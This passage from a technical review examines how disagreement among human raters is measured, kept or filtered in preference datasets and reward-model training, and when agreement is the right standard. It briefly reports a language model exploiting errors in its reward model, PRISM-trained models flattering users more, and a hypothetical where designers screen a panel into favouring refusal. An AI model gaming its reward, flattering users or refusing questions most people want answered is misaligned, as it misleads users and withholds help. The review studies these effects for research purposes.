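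*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) draws on a much wider range of raters, with 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants wrote their own prompts, and the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Each rating links to a pseudonymous profile with the participant's demographics, how they want AI to behave and a short description of their values in their own words.

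Because participants wrote their own prompts, most answers have only one rater, so a project could not calculate agreement scores. This protects unusual opinions but makes it hard to tell whether two people disagree or simply asked different things. Kirk and colleagues partly solve this by finding near-identical prompts. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed when the prompts matched.

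The profiles show how much a ranking of models can depend on who rates them. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and one Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Rankings from 100 randomly chosen people were noisy, so chance may explain part of these shifts. In another test, Kirk and colleagues let samples of 100 Americans choose a model for everyone. The models chosen by all-white samples served the population on average at least as well as those chosen by representative samples, but they served non-white people worse.

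Individual labels reveal little about raters' values if the answers being compared are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, the dataset cannot record this difference.

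The researchers, most of them at Meta, tested how common this problem is. They had 15,000 people in five countries choose between answers written to reflect different values, and compared their choices with what 21 models wrote by default. In English, the models favored secular and self-expressive values, and the range of their scores covered only 41% of people's scores. Some of the spread among people must be due to chance, since each person's score averages only about seven choices. But the models clearly tended to leave out traditional values. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model for four answers "that represent diverse values", this rose to 60%.

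The Community Alignment dataset, built with this method, has 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, and 44% of the judgments come with a written explanation. The experiment also makes any agreement score harder to interpret, because raters who compare four secular answers may all choose the clearest one, which would not show that they share values.

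In 2026, Kellert and colleagues published individual scores for 6,323 answers to questions about COVID-19 from people in Ecuador and Peru. Four students in Arizona scored how well the answers matched public health guidance. The question explained 34% of the variance in scores and the rater only 1%. Kellert and colleagues conclude that disagreement comes from difficult questions and not from individual raters, but these figures don't establish that. The 34% measures how much average scores differ between questions, which could be large even if all four raters always agreed. The 1% shows that the raters were about equally strict overall, but they could still have disagreed about particular answers.

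### The Learning with Disagreements contests

Since 2021, researchers have organized three Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) contests, in which teams train systems on the same individual labels. The 2021 edition combined six existing datasets of text and images. More than 100 groups downloaded the data, but very few submitted results. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues suggest in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) that the baselines may have been too hard to beat and that few groups had expertise in both language and images.

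For 2023, the organizers chose four datasets on hate speech, sexism, abuse and offensive language, and about 30 teams took part. In one dataset, three Muslim immigrants to the United Kingdom and three other people labeled tweets about Brexit. Whenever all three members of one group disagreed with all three of the other, the immigrants labeled the tweet as hate speech and the others did not. The organizers broke these three-three ties at random to produce a single label, so only the individual labels preserve this pattern.

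The 2025 edition drew 15 teams. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe its four datasets:

| Dataset | What raters judge | Items | Raters in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
| Irony | Whether a reply on social media is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 |
| Paraphrase | How close two questions are in meaning, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
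| VariErr NLI | Whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither | 500 | 4 |

Teams could enter two tasks. In the first, a system predicts the soft label, which is the share of raters who chose each option. In the second, it predicts the label each rater gave.

For a soft label with target shares *t<sub>c</sub>* and predicted shares *p<sub>c</sub>*, the organizers used two distances:

$$\text{Manhattan} = \sum_c |p_c - t_c|, \qquad \text{Wasserstein} = \sum_c |P_c - T_c|$$

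*P<sub>c</sub>* and *T<sub>c</sub>* are the shares at or below option *c*. The Wasserstein distance suits ordered scales because it measures how far a system's prediction would have to move along the scale to match the target. To score predictions of individual raters' labels, the organizers used the share of wrong labels on the irony and VariErr datasets. On the other two, they used the average distance between predicted and actual scores, divided by the length of the scale.

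In one item from the sarcasm dataset, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four raters scored the reply 1, 3, 1 and 2. The table compares three possible predictions.

| Predicted scores, in the same order | Manhattan | Wasserstein | Individual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1, 6, 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 3, 1, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Manhattan distance gives the first two predictions the same error, although a 2 is much closer to the true 3 than a 6 is. The third prediction has a perfect soft label but gives every rater the wrong score, so a perfect soft label doesn't show that a system can predict individual raters.

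### Can a system predict one rater?

The next table compares the best system's error on each dataset with the error of a baseline that always gives the most common answer in the training data.

| Dataset | Soft label: best system | Soft label: baseline | Individual raters: best system | Individual raters: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
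| Paraphrase | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| VariErr NLI | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Opt-ICL, the overall winner, came first on sarcasm and irony. Its developers trained a large language model on more than 40 datasets in which raters often disagreed, and then on each contest dataset. To predict a rater's label, they showed the model as many of that rater's past labels as would fit in its input. The twinhter team won on the two small datasets. They trained BERT, a much smaller and older language model, on each text together with information about the rater.

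In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe their entry, which came second overall. They trained no model for it, but showed GPT-4o ten of a rater's past labels and asked it for the next one. All three leading teams first predicted individual raters' labels, then combined the predictions into a soft label.

The best evidence that raters differ in stable ways comes from the winning team's tests of its system, Opt-ICL. Including a rater's past labels greatly improved predictions on every dataset, which would not happen if disagreement were only random error. Including demographics made almost no difference. Other teams found demographics useful, particularly nationality and ethnicity, but their systems were smaller models that learned less from examples.

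Results varied widely across datasets. On paraphrases, the best system was off by an average of 0.8 points on an 11-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the baseline. On irony, it got 29% of labels wrong, compared with 32% for the baseline, and no other team beat the baseline by a significant margin. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that this is because the irony dataset has too many raters. But the sarcasm dataset has more raters and fewer labels from each (about 37, compared with about 186), and systems improved on the baseline much more there.

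Part of the success on paraphrases probably comes from learning how raters use the scale. Ignatev and colleagues found that one of the four raters often gave a score of 0, which two others rarely used, and that their models reproduced this pattern. A better baseline would predict each rater's most common score, which would show how much the systems had learned beyond such habits. The two small datasets have only 50 test items each, and the leading systems used the raters' written explanations. Explanations of past labels are fair evidence about a rater, but an explanation of the item to be predicted would reveal most of the answer.

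For VariErr, the contest used the raters' first labels, given before they reviewed their reasons after a month and rejected about one in nine of them. A system therefore gets credit for predicting a mistake that the rater later withdrew.

Models also tended to predict agreement where people disagreed. In one irony item, someone recalls when rupees were made of silver, and the reply is "How old are you?" Ignatev and colleagues' models predicted that the reply was not ironic, although most raters found it ironic. A project that used such predictions to decide which pairs need more raters would miss some of the pairs that raters disagree on.

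Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data. The contest therefore shows that a system can partly predict the labels of raters it has already seen, but it doesn't show whether a system can do the same for new raters or for the users of a chatbot.

### More items or more raters

A project collecting 1,000 labels can have one person judge each of 1,000 items or 100 people judge each of ten items. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) report Google's research on this choice for tests that compare two models. They conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten are often necessary.

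The underlying simulations are in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drew one model's answers from the same distribution as the human raters' and made a second model worse by altering some of its answers. They looked for the smallest number of labels needed to tell reliably which model was better. The table gives the results with 30% of the second model's answers altered.

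| Dataset | Matching the majority label: labels needed | Raters per item | Matching the full range of labels: labels needed | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| D3code (offensiveness, 21 countries) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

A developer who only wants to know how often a model matches the majority should label more items rather than collect more labels per item. In simulations with 2,500 labels on toxic comments, the better model scored higher 86% of the time with one rater per item, but only 23% of the time with 250 raters on each of ten items. When the measure compared the full range of labels, the better model scored higher less often with five raters per item (78%) than with one (86%) or 250 (87%).

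This helps to explain why *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found an apparently opposite result, that rankings of systems were more stable with one rater per item than with two raters on half as many items. The study did not test large panels, and going from one rater per item to a few can make results worse before adding more raters improves them.

The most efficient designs in the table would be hard to use without changes. With 80 raters per conversation, 500 labels cover only about six conversations, far too few to represent the subjects people raise with a chatbot. Real models are also often closer in quality than the simulated pair, and the researchers could not afford to collect new labels to check their results.

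The first simulations also treated the raters of each item as a fresh sample, although the same people usually label many items and bring the same habits to each. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by tracking raters across items. For toxic comments, the number of labels needed to compare models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For measures of the full range, it rose from 500 to 1,000 or 2,500, depending on the measure. This correction requires rater identifiers, so users of a dataset without them are likely to be too confident about which model is better.

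These results are all about testing models. A reward model has to learn from many different prompts, so the best way to divide a training budget could be quite different.

### What it costs to keep individual labels

Larger panels take more time and money. At two minutes per conversation, the 123 raters in DICES spend a combined four hours or so on each item, while five raters would need ten minutes. PRISM paid 1,500 people £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, or roughly £15,750 in total. That is 23p per rated answer before platform fees, and ten raters per answer would raise it to £2.30.

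Detailed profiles also make people easier to identify. PRISM combines demographics with conversations about religion, politics and relationships. Kirk and colleagues checked for personal details and prohibit users from identifying participants, but acknowledge that privacy risks remain. In DICES-350, each combination of age group, gender and race or ethnicity has about four raters on average. In the contest, Opt-ICL gained much more from past labels than from demographics, so a project could partly address the problem by releasing labels under pseudonyms and withholding most of the profile. A long series of judgments about abortion or religion would still reveal a lot about the rater.

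Developers also lose a single accuracy figure. The 2025 contest used different measures for different datasets, and the largest possible Wasserstein distance depends on the rating scale, so the organizers could not average the scores. They averaged each team's ranks, which put Opt-ICL first overall even though twinhter made less than half as many errors in predicting individual raters on VariErr. A developer choosing between the two would first have to decide whether the system needs to handle hundreds of raters or closely predict the labels of four.

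## Training reward models on disagreement

Most developers reduce their labels to one reward per answer, so removing raters changes the reward. In the ten-rater example, 74% of labels on a contested pair favor the majority's answer, *A*, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gap is ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. Without the minority raters, 90% of labels favor *A* and the gap rises to ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20.

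The gap on uncontested pairs is 2.20 with or without the minority raters, because all ten raters are equally careful. Removing the minority raters therefore makes contested pairs look exactly like uncontested ones. Taking the majority vote of all ten raters raises the gap on contested pairs further, to about 4, because the vote favors *A* on about 98% of them.

### What a larger gap does in training

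Training magnifies differences in reward, and more so at higher values of β, which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. The table shows how often a model at the idealized optimum would write the minority's answer if it wrote both answers equally often before training.

| β | All ten raters (gap 1.05) | Without the two minority raters (gap 2.20) |
|---|---|---|
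| 1 | 26% | 10% |
| 2 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 0.003% | Less than one in a billion |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually train with a β between 10 and 100, which the paper writes as a penalty of 0.01 to 0.1. At those settings, users would hardly ever see the minority's answer, even if the project had kept the minority raters. Without the penalty, the optimal model always writes the top-scoring answer (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*).

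The size of the gap still matters when the answers differ in other ways. Suppose the answer the minority prefers is also clearer, and the reward model adds 1.5 points for clarity. That answer then scores 0.45 points higher than the other if the model is trained on all ten raters' labels, but 0.70 points lower if the minority raters are removed.

Even with β set to 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split only if the starting model writes both answers equally often. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the starting model's bias toward one answer carries over to the trained model. If the starting model writes *B* 1% of the time and raters are evenly divided, the trained model will still write *B* only 1% of the time.

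Slocum and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't change the reward. The usual penalty keeps the model close to its starting point and its answers varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, weights these two effects separately, so developers can increase variety without holding the model closer to its starting point. At one setting, the model produces each answer in proportion to its support among raters, apart from the starting model's influence. When they trained a model this way on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, its stories about a doctor and a relative varied more in names and relationships, and the text suffered less than when they simply made word choice more random.

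Exact proportions also preserve mistakes. On an uncontested pair in the ten-rater example, a proportional model would write the worse answer 10% of the time, because raters choose it that often by accident. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell at high levels of variety and that a middle setting worked best. They suggest that some extra weight for the majority helps when disagreement is random error.

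### Clear winners on divided pairs

Reward models could at least score two answers closer together when raters disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, which found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of MultiPref's pairs. They used the gap between the two scores to identify pairs where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Reward models that give each answer a single number scored between 0.40 and 0.49, including those trained on every rater's label, while guessing scores 0.5.

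The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers is a poor way to detect disagreement, because a small gap can mean either that raters are split or that they all find the answers equally good. A model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores put the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they were split and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie.

Language models used as judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner on 73.8% of pairs that divided raters and 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed on a winner. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%.

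Later work has confirmed that raters often split, though the counts can mislead. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found raters on opposite sides of 45.6% of MultiPref's pairs, using a broader definition of disagreement than Zhang and colleagues. They see structure in these splits that random noise would not produce. But four raters who share one view and each make random mistakes 10% of the time will still disagree on 34% of pairs. The more useful advances since 2024 are in how developers can use the labels.

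### Soft labels

A developer can train a reward model on soft labels instead of majority labels. If *t* is the share of raters who chose *A* and *d* is the reward gap, the model minimizes

$$-t\log\sigma(d) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The best gap is ln(*t*/(1 − *t*)), which is 1.05 for the contested pair above. Copying each pair into the training data once per label gives the same result if every pair has the same number of raters. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for this approach on the grounds that the spread of people's labels is the correct answer when they are truly uncertain.

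In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared soft labels with majority labels on the same base model. They used RewardBench, where every prompt has a fixed winner, and PPE-P, which consists of users' votes on chatbot answers. The last column is the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Training labels | RewardBench | PPE-P | PPE-P Brier score |
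|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

On MultiPref, models trained on majority labels did better than those trained on soft labels on the test with fixed winners, but worse on users' votes. On HelpSteer3, soft labels did better on both. Models trained on soft labels had better Brier scores in each comparison, but only one of the four models beat 0.25, the score for always predicting 50%.

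Fang and colleagues also trained a language model against the reward models built on MultiPref. With the reward model that used majority labels, the language model soon exploited errors in the reward, and its quality fell quickly. It maintained its quality better with the reward model that used soft labels. But the study measured quality with another reward model that gives each answer one number, so the result provides little evidence about whether minority raters would have liked the answers.

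Few projects have enough raters for an accurate soft label. If four of the ten raters label a contested pair, all four will choose the majority's answer about a quarter of the time, and the pair will look unanimous. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared training models on soft labels for images with training them on one rater's label at a time. The two methods performed similarly when each image had many labels, but learning from individual labels did better in all 12 comparisons when each image had few.

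Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that some disagreement is always error, even on subjective tasks, so not every label should be kept. They recommend clearer tasks, rater training and pilot studies to reduce errors before treating the remaining disagreement as information. Reducing errors matters more with soft labels, which carry a careless rater's label into training at full weight.

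### Predicting a range of rewards

A reward model can also predict how much raters' opinions of an answer vary. In the most common version, each answer has a mean reward μ and a standard deviation *s*, and

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. This version can distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that some people love and others hate, which a single number can't do.

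Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone don't contain enough information to separate the means from the standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted choice unchanged. For example, a 74% preference for *A* fits a difference in means of 0.64 with a combined standard deviation of 1 just as well as a difference of 6.4 with a combined standard deviation of 10.

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the share of raters who reported a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. If two responses' rewards differ by less than 0.5, the model counts the pair as a tie. It counts a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant preference. On MultiPref, its AUROC for identifying pairs that divided raters was 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. Both models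 predicted raters' choices correctly about 66% of the time. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 had an AUROC of 0.648. The two models trained on rater shares could flag pairs that need more raters, but they would miss many divided pairs and flag many on which raters agreed.

Fang and colleagues instead add two labels to each answer, one for whether it meets a low standard of quality and one for whether it meets a high standard. Suppose the standards are −1 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of meeting the first and a 50% chance of meeting the second. The mean of its quality score must then be 1 and the standard deviation 2. When a DeepSeek model supplied the extra labels and the reward model was trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench rose to 80.4%. Accuracy on users' votes was 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% for plain soft labels.

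The extra labels also weaken the experiment. They came from language models and other reward models, and the methods in the comparison did not receive them, so the gain on RewardBench may come from information in the DeepSeek judge's scores. The estimated spread may depend on how hard those scores are to predict as well as on how much people differ.

A normal distribution has one peak, so it fits the scores badly when raters split eight to two. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score. Repeating this 32 times gives a set of scores that can form several clusters. On HelpSteer2, the model's scores formed separate clusters for 63.2% of answers that some raters scored low and others high, but also for 37.6% of answers on which raters broadly agreed, with scores within one point of each other.

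This model averaged 66.2 across standard benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for a single-number model trained on the same data. Much of the lead comes from one benchmark, RMB, without which the averages are 63.9 and 61.9.

Developers also have to decide what to do with the spread. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's mean and got slightly better choices, with gains of less than 0.4 points. This penalty favors answers that nobody dislikes. If eight raters give an answer 2 and two give it −2, its mean is 1.2 and its standard deviation is 1.6, so its adjusted score is 0.56. An answer that all ten rate at 1 would keep its score of 1 and be chosen instead. The penalty spares the two dissenters an answer they dislike, but it would also count against an answer that only they love.

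### A reward for each rater

If the data include rater identifiers, a developer can train a reward model that takes the rater as an input. On a contested pair in the ten-rater example, the model would ideally learn a reward gap of 2.20 for majority raters and −2.20 for minority raters. Neither group's labels would count as errors in the other group's reward.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this idea on the people who had supplied the preferences. They used a method that trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. Each person gets a learned profile, which is a weighted mix of components that everyone shares, so people with similar tastes can have similar profiles. For each preference pair, training minimizes

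$$-\big[\alpha\log\sigma(d_u) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(d_0)\big]$$

Here *d<sub>u</sub>* is the model's implied reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers when it uses person *u*'s profile, and *d*<sub>0</sub> is the gap when it uses a generic profile, meant for anyone who gave no preferences. The parameter α sets the balance between the two.

Two years after the PRISM study, 530 of its participants from 52 countries returned. Each of them talked to four models without knowing which was which:

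- an ordinary Llama model;
- the same kind of model with a written description of the participant;
- a model trained on everyone's PRISM preferences pooled together; and
- a model trained with personal profiles.

Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM to the other two. Personal profiles added only a marginal improvement over pooled preferences.

That counts against the view that developers need a separate reward for each person. It also shows that labels from a varied group can be useful without an agreement filter, though Kirk and colleagues did not train a filtered version for comparison. They point out that the pooled model could have learned some personal tastes indirectly, because people with different tastes tend to ask different things. An average over 530 people could also hide larger benefits for the few with unusual views, and some tastes may have changed in two years.

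Reward models may have less room for improvement than one would expect. In *PEBS* (2026), a single reward model trained on pooled PRISM preferences correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices of people who had contributed no training data. If these people were as inconsistent as the ten who repeated their comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, even a perfect model of each person would correctly predict only about 80% of their choices.

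Personal rewards also have drawbacks. Both models trained on PRISM were wordier than the ordinary model, flattered users more and did more to build a relationship with them. Participants rewarded this in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects. Filtering out unusual preferences might not help, since most people seem to like being flattered.

### Juries and the worst-off group

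A chatbot often has to give everybody the same answer, so someone must decide how to combine the predicted preferences. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes this choice explicit. A model learns to predict each rater's label, and the developer decides which kinds of raters sit on a jury and in what proportion. The jury's predicted vote becomes the label. Ali and colleagues credit this approach with recovering minority views that majority voting loses.

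In the ten-rater example, though, a jury of three majority and two minority raters would still choose the majority's answer by three votes to two. Giving a minority more seats changes the outcome only if the minority gets at least half the seats or if the developer averages the jurors' predictions instead of counting votes. The outcome also depends on how well the model predicts individual raters. In the 2025 Learning with Disagreements contest, the best system got 29% of raters' irony labels wrong.

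Ali and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much the choice of raters matters. They trained models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, using direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model. GPT-4o mini scored the models' answers. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity scores by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised them by 0.046.

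How the researchers processed the ratings made a larger difference. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.084 more than majority voting did. Reducing the five-point scale to two options made the drop in toxicity 0.044 smaller, though some of that may be due to the loss of neutral ratings. The training algorithm mattered most. On a combined dataset, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by only 0.020. Routine technical decisions could therefore outweigh the benefit of choosing raters carefully.

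A developer could instead choose the model that does best for whichever group it serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this objective in 2024 under the name MaxMin-RLHF:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

Here π is the language model and *r<sub>g</sub>* is the reward of group *g*. Suppose that on a contested pair each group gets 2.20 points from its preferred answer and nothing from the other. The objective is highest when the model writes each answer half the time, which gives each group an average of 1.10 points. A third answer that gave both groups more than 1.10 points would score even higher, which is the best argument for this approach.

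This calculation does not depend on group size. One dissenter in a hundred would get the same half share as two in ten, and so would a group of spammers who all choose the longer answer. The result does depend on how developers measure each group's reward. If the minority raters were less careful and followed their own view only 80% of the time, their fitted gap would be 1.39 instead of 2.20. The smaller gap would make them look worse off, so the objective would give them their preferred answer 61% of the time instead of half.

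There is little evidence from real raters. Zhang and colleagues noted that earlier work on personalized rewards and alternative objectives such as this one had relied on simulated disagreements. *PRISM-X* has since provided some of this evidence for personalization.

### Do the tests favor consensus?

Several experiments support developers who filter out disagreement. NVIDIA's reward models scored about a point higher on RewardBench after the company removed pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. *RE-PO* gives less weight to raters it estimates to be unreliable. It raised the win rate of a Llama model trained on MultiPref from 36.7% to 41.1% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers.

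*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) suggests that filtering out too many low-agreement comparisons can make a reward model less accurate. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons between summaries. The set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate model, but the most accurate came from a set with a range of agreement levels rather than the set with the highest agreement. They argue that raters agree most when one summary is obviously bad, and that such comparisons teach a model little about finer differences.

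The training set also affected which qualities the models judged accurately. The model trained on high-agreement comparisons tracked experts' ratings of factual consistency much better than the one trained on mixed agreement (rank correlation 0.75 against 0.35). The mixed-agreement model did better on coherence (0.54 against 0.35) and on whether a summary selected the important content (0.74 against 0.51). A project that keeps only unanimous comparisons may get a model that is good at catching factual errors but worse at recognizing important content.

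Accuracy tests also miss the main effect of removing minority raters. In the ten-rater example, the gap favors *A* whether it is 1.05 or 2.20, so both reward models choose *A* on contested pairs and match 74% of the raters' labels. But their predicted probabilities differ, and the model trained without the minority raters has a worse Brier score on these labels, 0.218 compared with 0.192 for the model trained on all ten.

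Tests that use language models as judges are also biased. When human raters were divided over whether a model should answer a request or refuse it, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested preferred the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On requests with several possible meanings, a judge gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several meanings and 6.94 to responses that asked for clarification. A model trained to refuse or ask for clarification, as some raters wanted, would therefore score lower on these tests.

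The use of GPT-4o mini as the judge may also have affected Ali and colleagues' comparison of groups. Black participants rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, yet GPT-4o mini gave lower scores to the models trained on Black participants' ratings. White participants' stricter ratings may have trained the models better, but GPT-4o mini may also rate emotional awareness more like the White participants did. Its 85% agreement with human experts does not rule this out.

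Scoring reward models against each person's own choices removes the need to pick one winner per pair, but the selection of pairs still matters. The PRISM test set used in *P-GenRM* (2026) leaves out pairs that a participant rated less than 10% apart. Removing these close calls makes the test easier, but pairs on which people firmly disagree with each other remain. Researchers would have to report accuracy separately for people who usually disagree with the majority to find out whether a filter has hurt them.

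## When agreement is the right standard

Whether a project should remove raters for disagreeing depends on what it wants their judgments for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. Or, as representatives of the public, they can have the authority to decide how the model should behave.

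### What raters' judgments are for

When a rater's job is to apply the designers' judgment, the rater should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any label they think is wrong. Gold questions are the natural test because the designers write the answers. Agreement with other raters is cheaper to measure but is weaker evidence, since two raters can match because they share a misunderstanding. Majority labels still make sense here because every rater is trying to give the designers' answer, so one who disagrees with the majority has probably made a mistake.

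When ratings are used as evidence about facts, there is also a single correct answer, so agreement scores and majority labels can work if most raters know the subject. They fail when lay raters outvote a specialist. Coyne regards gold answers written by the designers as a sign of the extension account. But if the answer comes from an independent source, such as a drug reference, a gold question tests what the rater knows.

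When raters supply evidence about a community's views, low agreement can be an accurate result. Gold questions would replace the community's answer with the designers', and a majority label would record an eight-to-two split as unanimous. Coyne therefore recommends keeping the share of raters who gave each answer. Scoring can still make sense if the project asks raters what most people think, because it can check their answers against a survey.

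Coyne compares raters with authority to a "mini-legislature". Their verdicts count because of who they are, so neither a gold question nor a low agreement score can show that one of them voted wrongly. They must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the designers must accept being bound by their verdicts. Majority rule could settle their disagreements, but Coyne notes that it is easier to defend when people who lose one vote can expect to win others. In the ten-rater example, the two minority raters would lose nearly every contested pair.

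### A public panel that the company has screened

Coyne calls it "flatly inconsistent" to combine authority with extension. Raters can speak for the public only if their judgment is independent of the designers'. Choosing them for agreement with the designers, training them on the designers' worked examples and overruling them when they deviate all reduce that independence.

Suppose 60% of the public want a chatbot to answer a certain kind of question and 40% want it to refuse. The designers favor refusing, and they screen candidates for their panel with a test that passes 90% of the people who agree with them and only 10% of those who don't. About 86% of the panel will favor refusing. The company could truthfully announce that a large majority of its panel had voted to refuse, even though the test had produced that majority.

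Coyne warns that such claims can amount to "responsibility laundering", because they make a harmful policy look partly like the raters' decision even though the designers kept control of it. Chalkidis found some basis for this worry in the documentation of six model families. The development teams most likely set the objectives themselves, on their companies' behalf. In many cases they also passed some authority to raters, whose behavior the companies' guidelines and onboarding had already shaped. Most of the documents contain no claim to represent human values, though, so few of these companies make the strongest version of the claim.

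The criticism does not apply to a company that is open about whose preferences it is using. OpenAI said in its InstructGPT paper that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, and testing candidates on agreement with those researchers fit that aim. A project with a representative panel can also dismiss members who don't do the work, as long as the test is equally hard for both sides of the argument and the project replaces them with similar people.

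### One policy or many opinions

Project managers can use a simpler, earlier distinction from *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021). The paper separates prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply one written policy, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own views. Prescriptive annotation corresponds to Coyne's extension account, and descriptive annotation mostly to evidence about a community. The choice depends on the purpose. A social media company needs prescriptive annotation to train a moderation system, while a researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive annotation.

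To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. Each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but received different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
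| Say whether it meets the criteria, using only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group, the most instructive for preference annotation, had a standard to apply but agreed no more than people giving personal opinions. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. A project that tells raters to choose the more "helpful" answer, with little explanation, is probably in the same position. If the people running it then remove raters for low agreement, they will remove some for their opinions while believing they are enforcing a policy.

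A low agreement score is much more informative when raters have detailed guidelines. If raters' mistakes were independent, 93.7% agreement would imply that each rater gave the label the policy required about 97% of the time. A rater who did so only 75% of the time would stand out. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement under a written policy as "a call to action", because either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. High agreement doesn't show that the policy is good, but outsiders can at least read it and object.

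### The case for consensus

A company needs its chatbot to treat similar requests alike, so it pays raters to apply its policy. It can reasonably stop employing a rater who keeps applying a different policy, however sincerely, as a newspaper would with a copy editor who ignored the house style.

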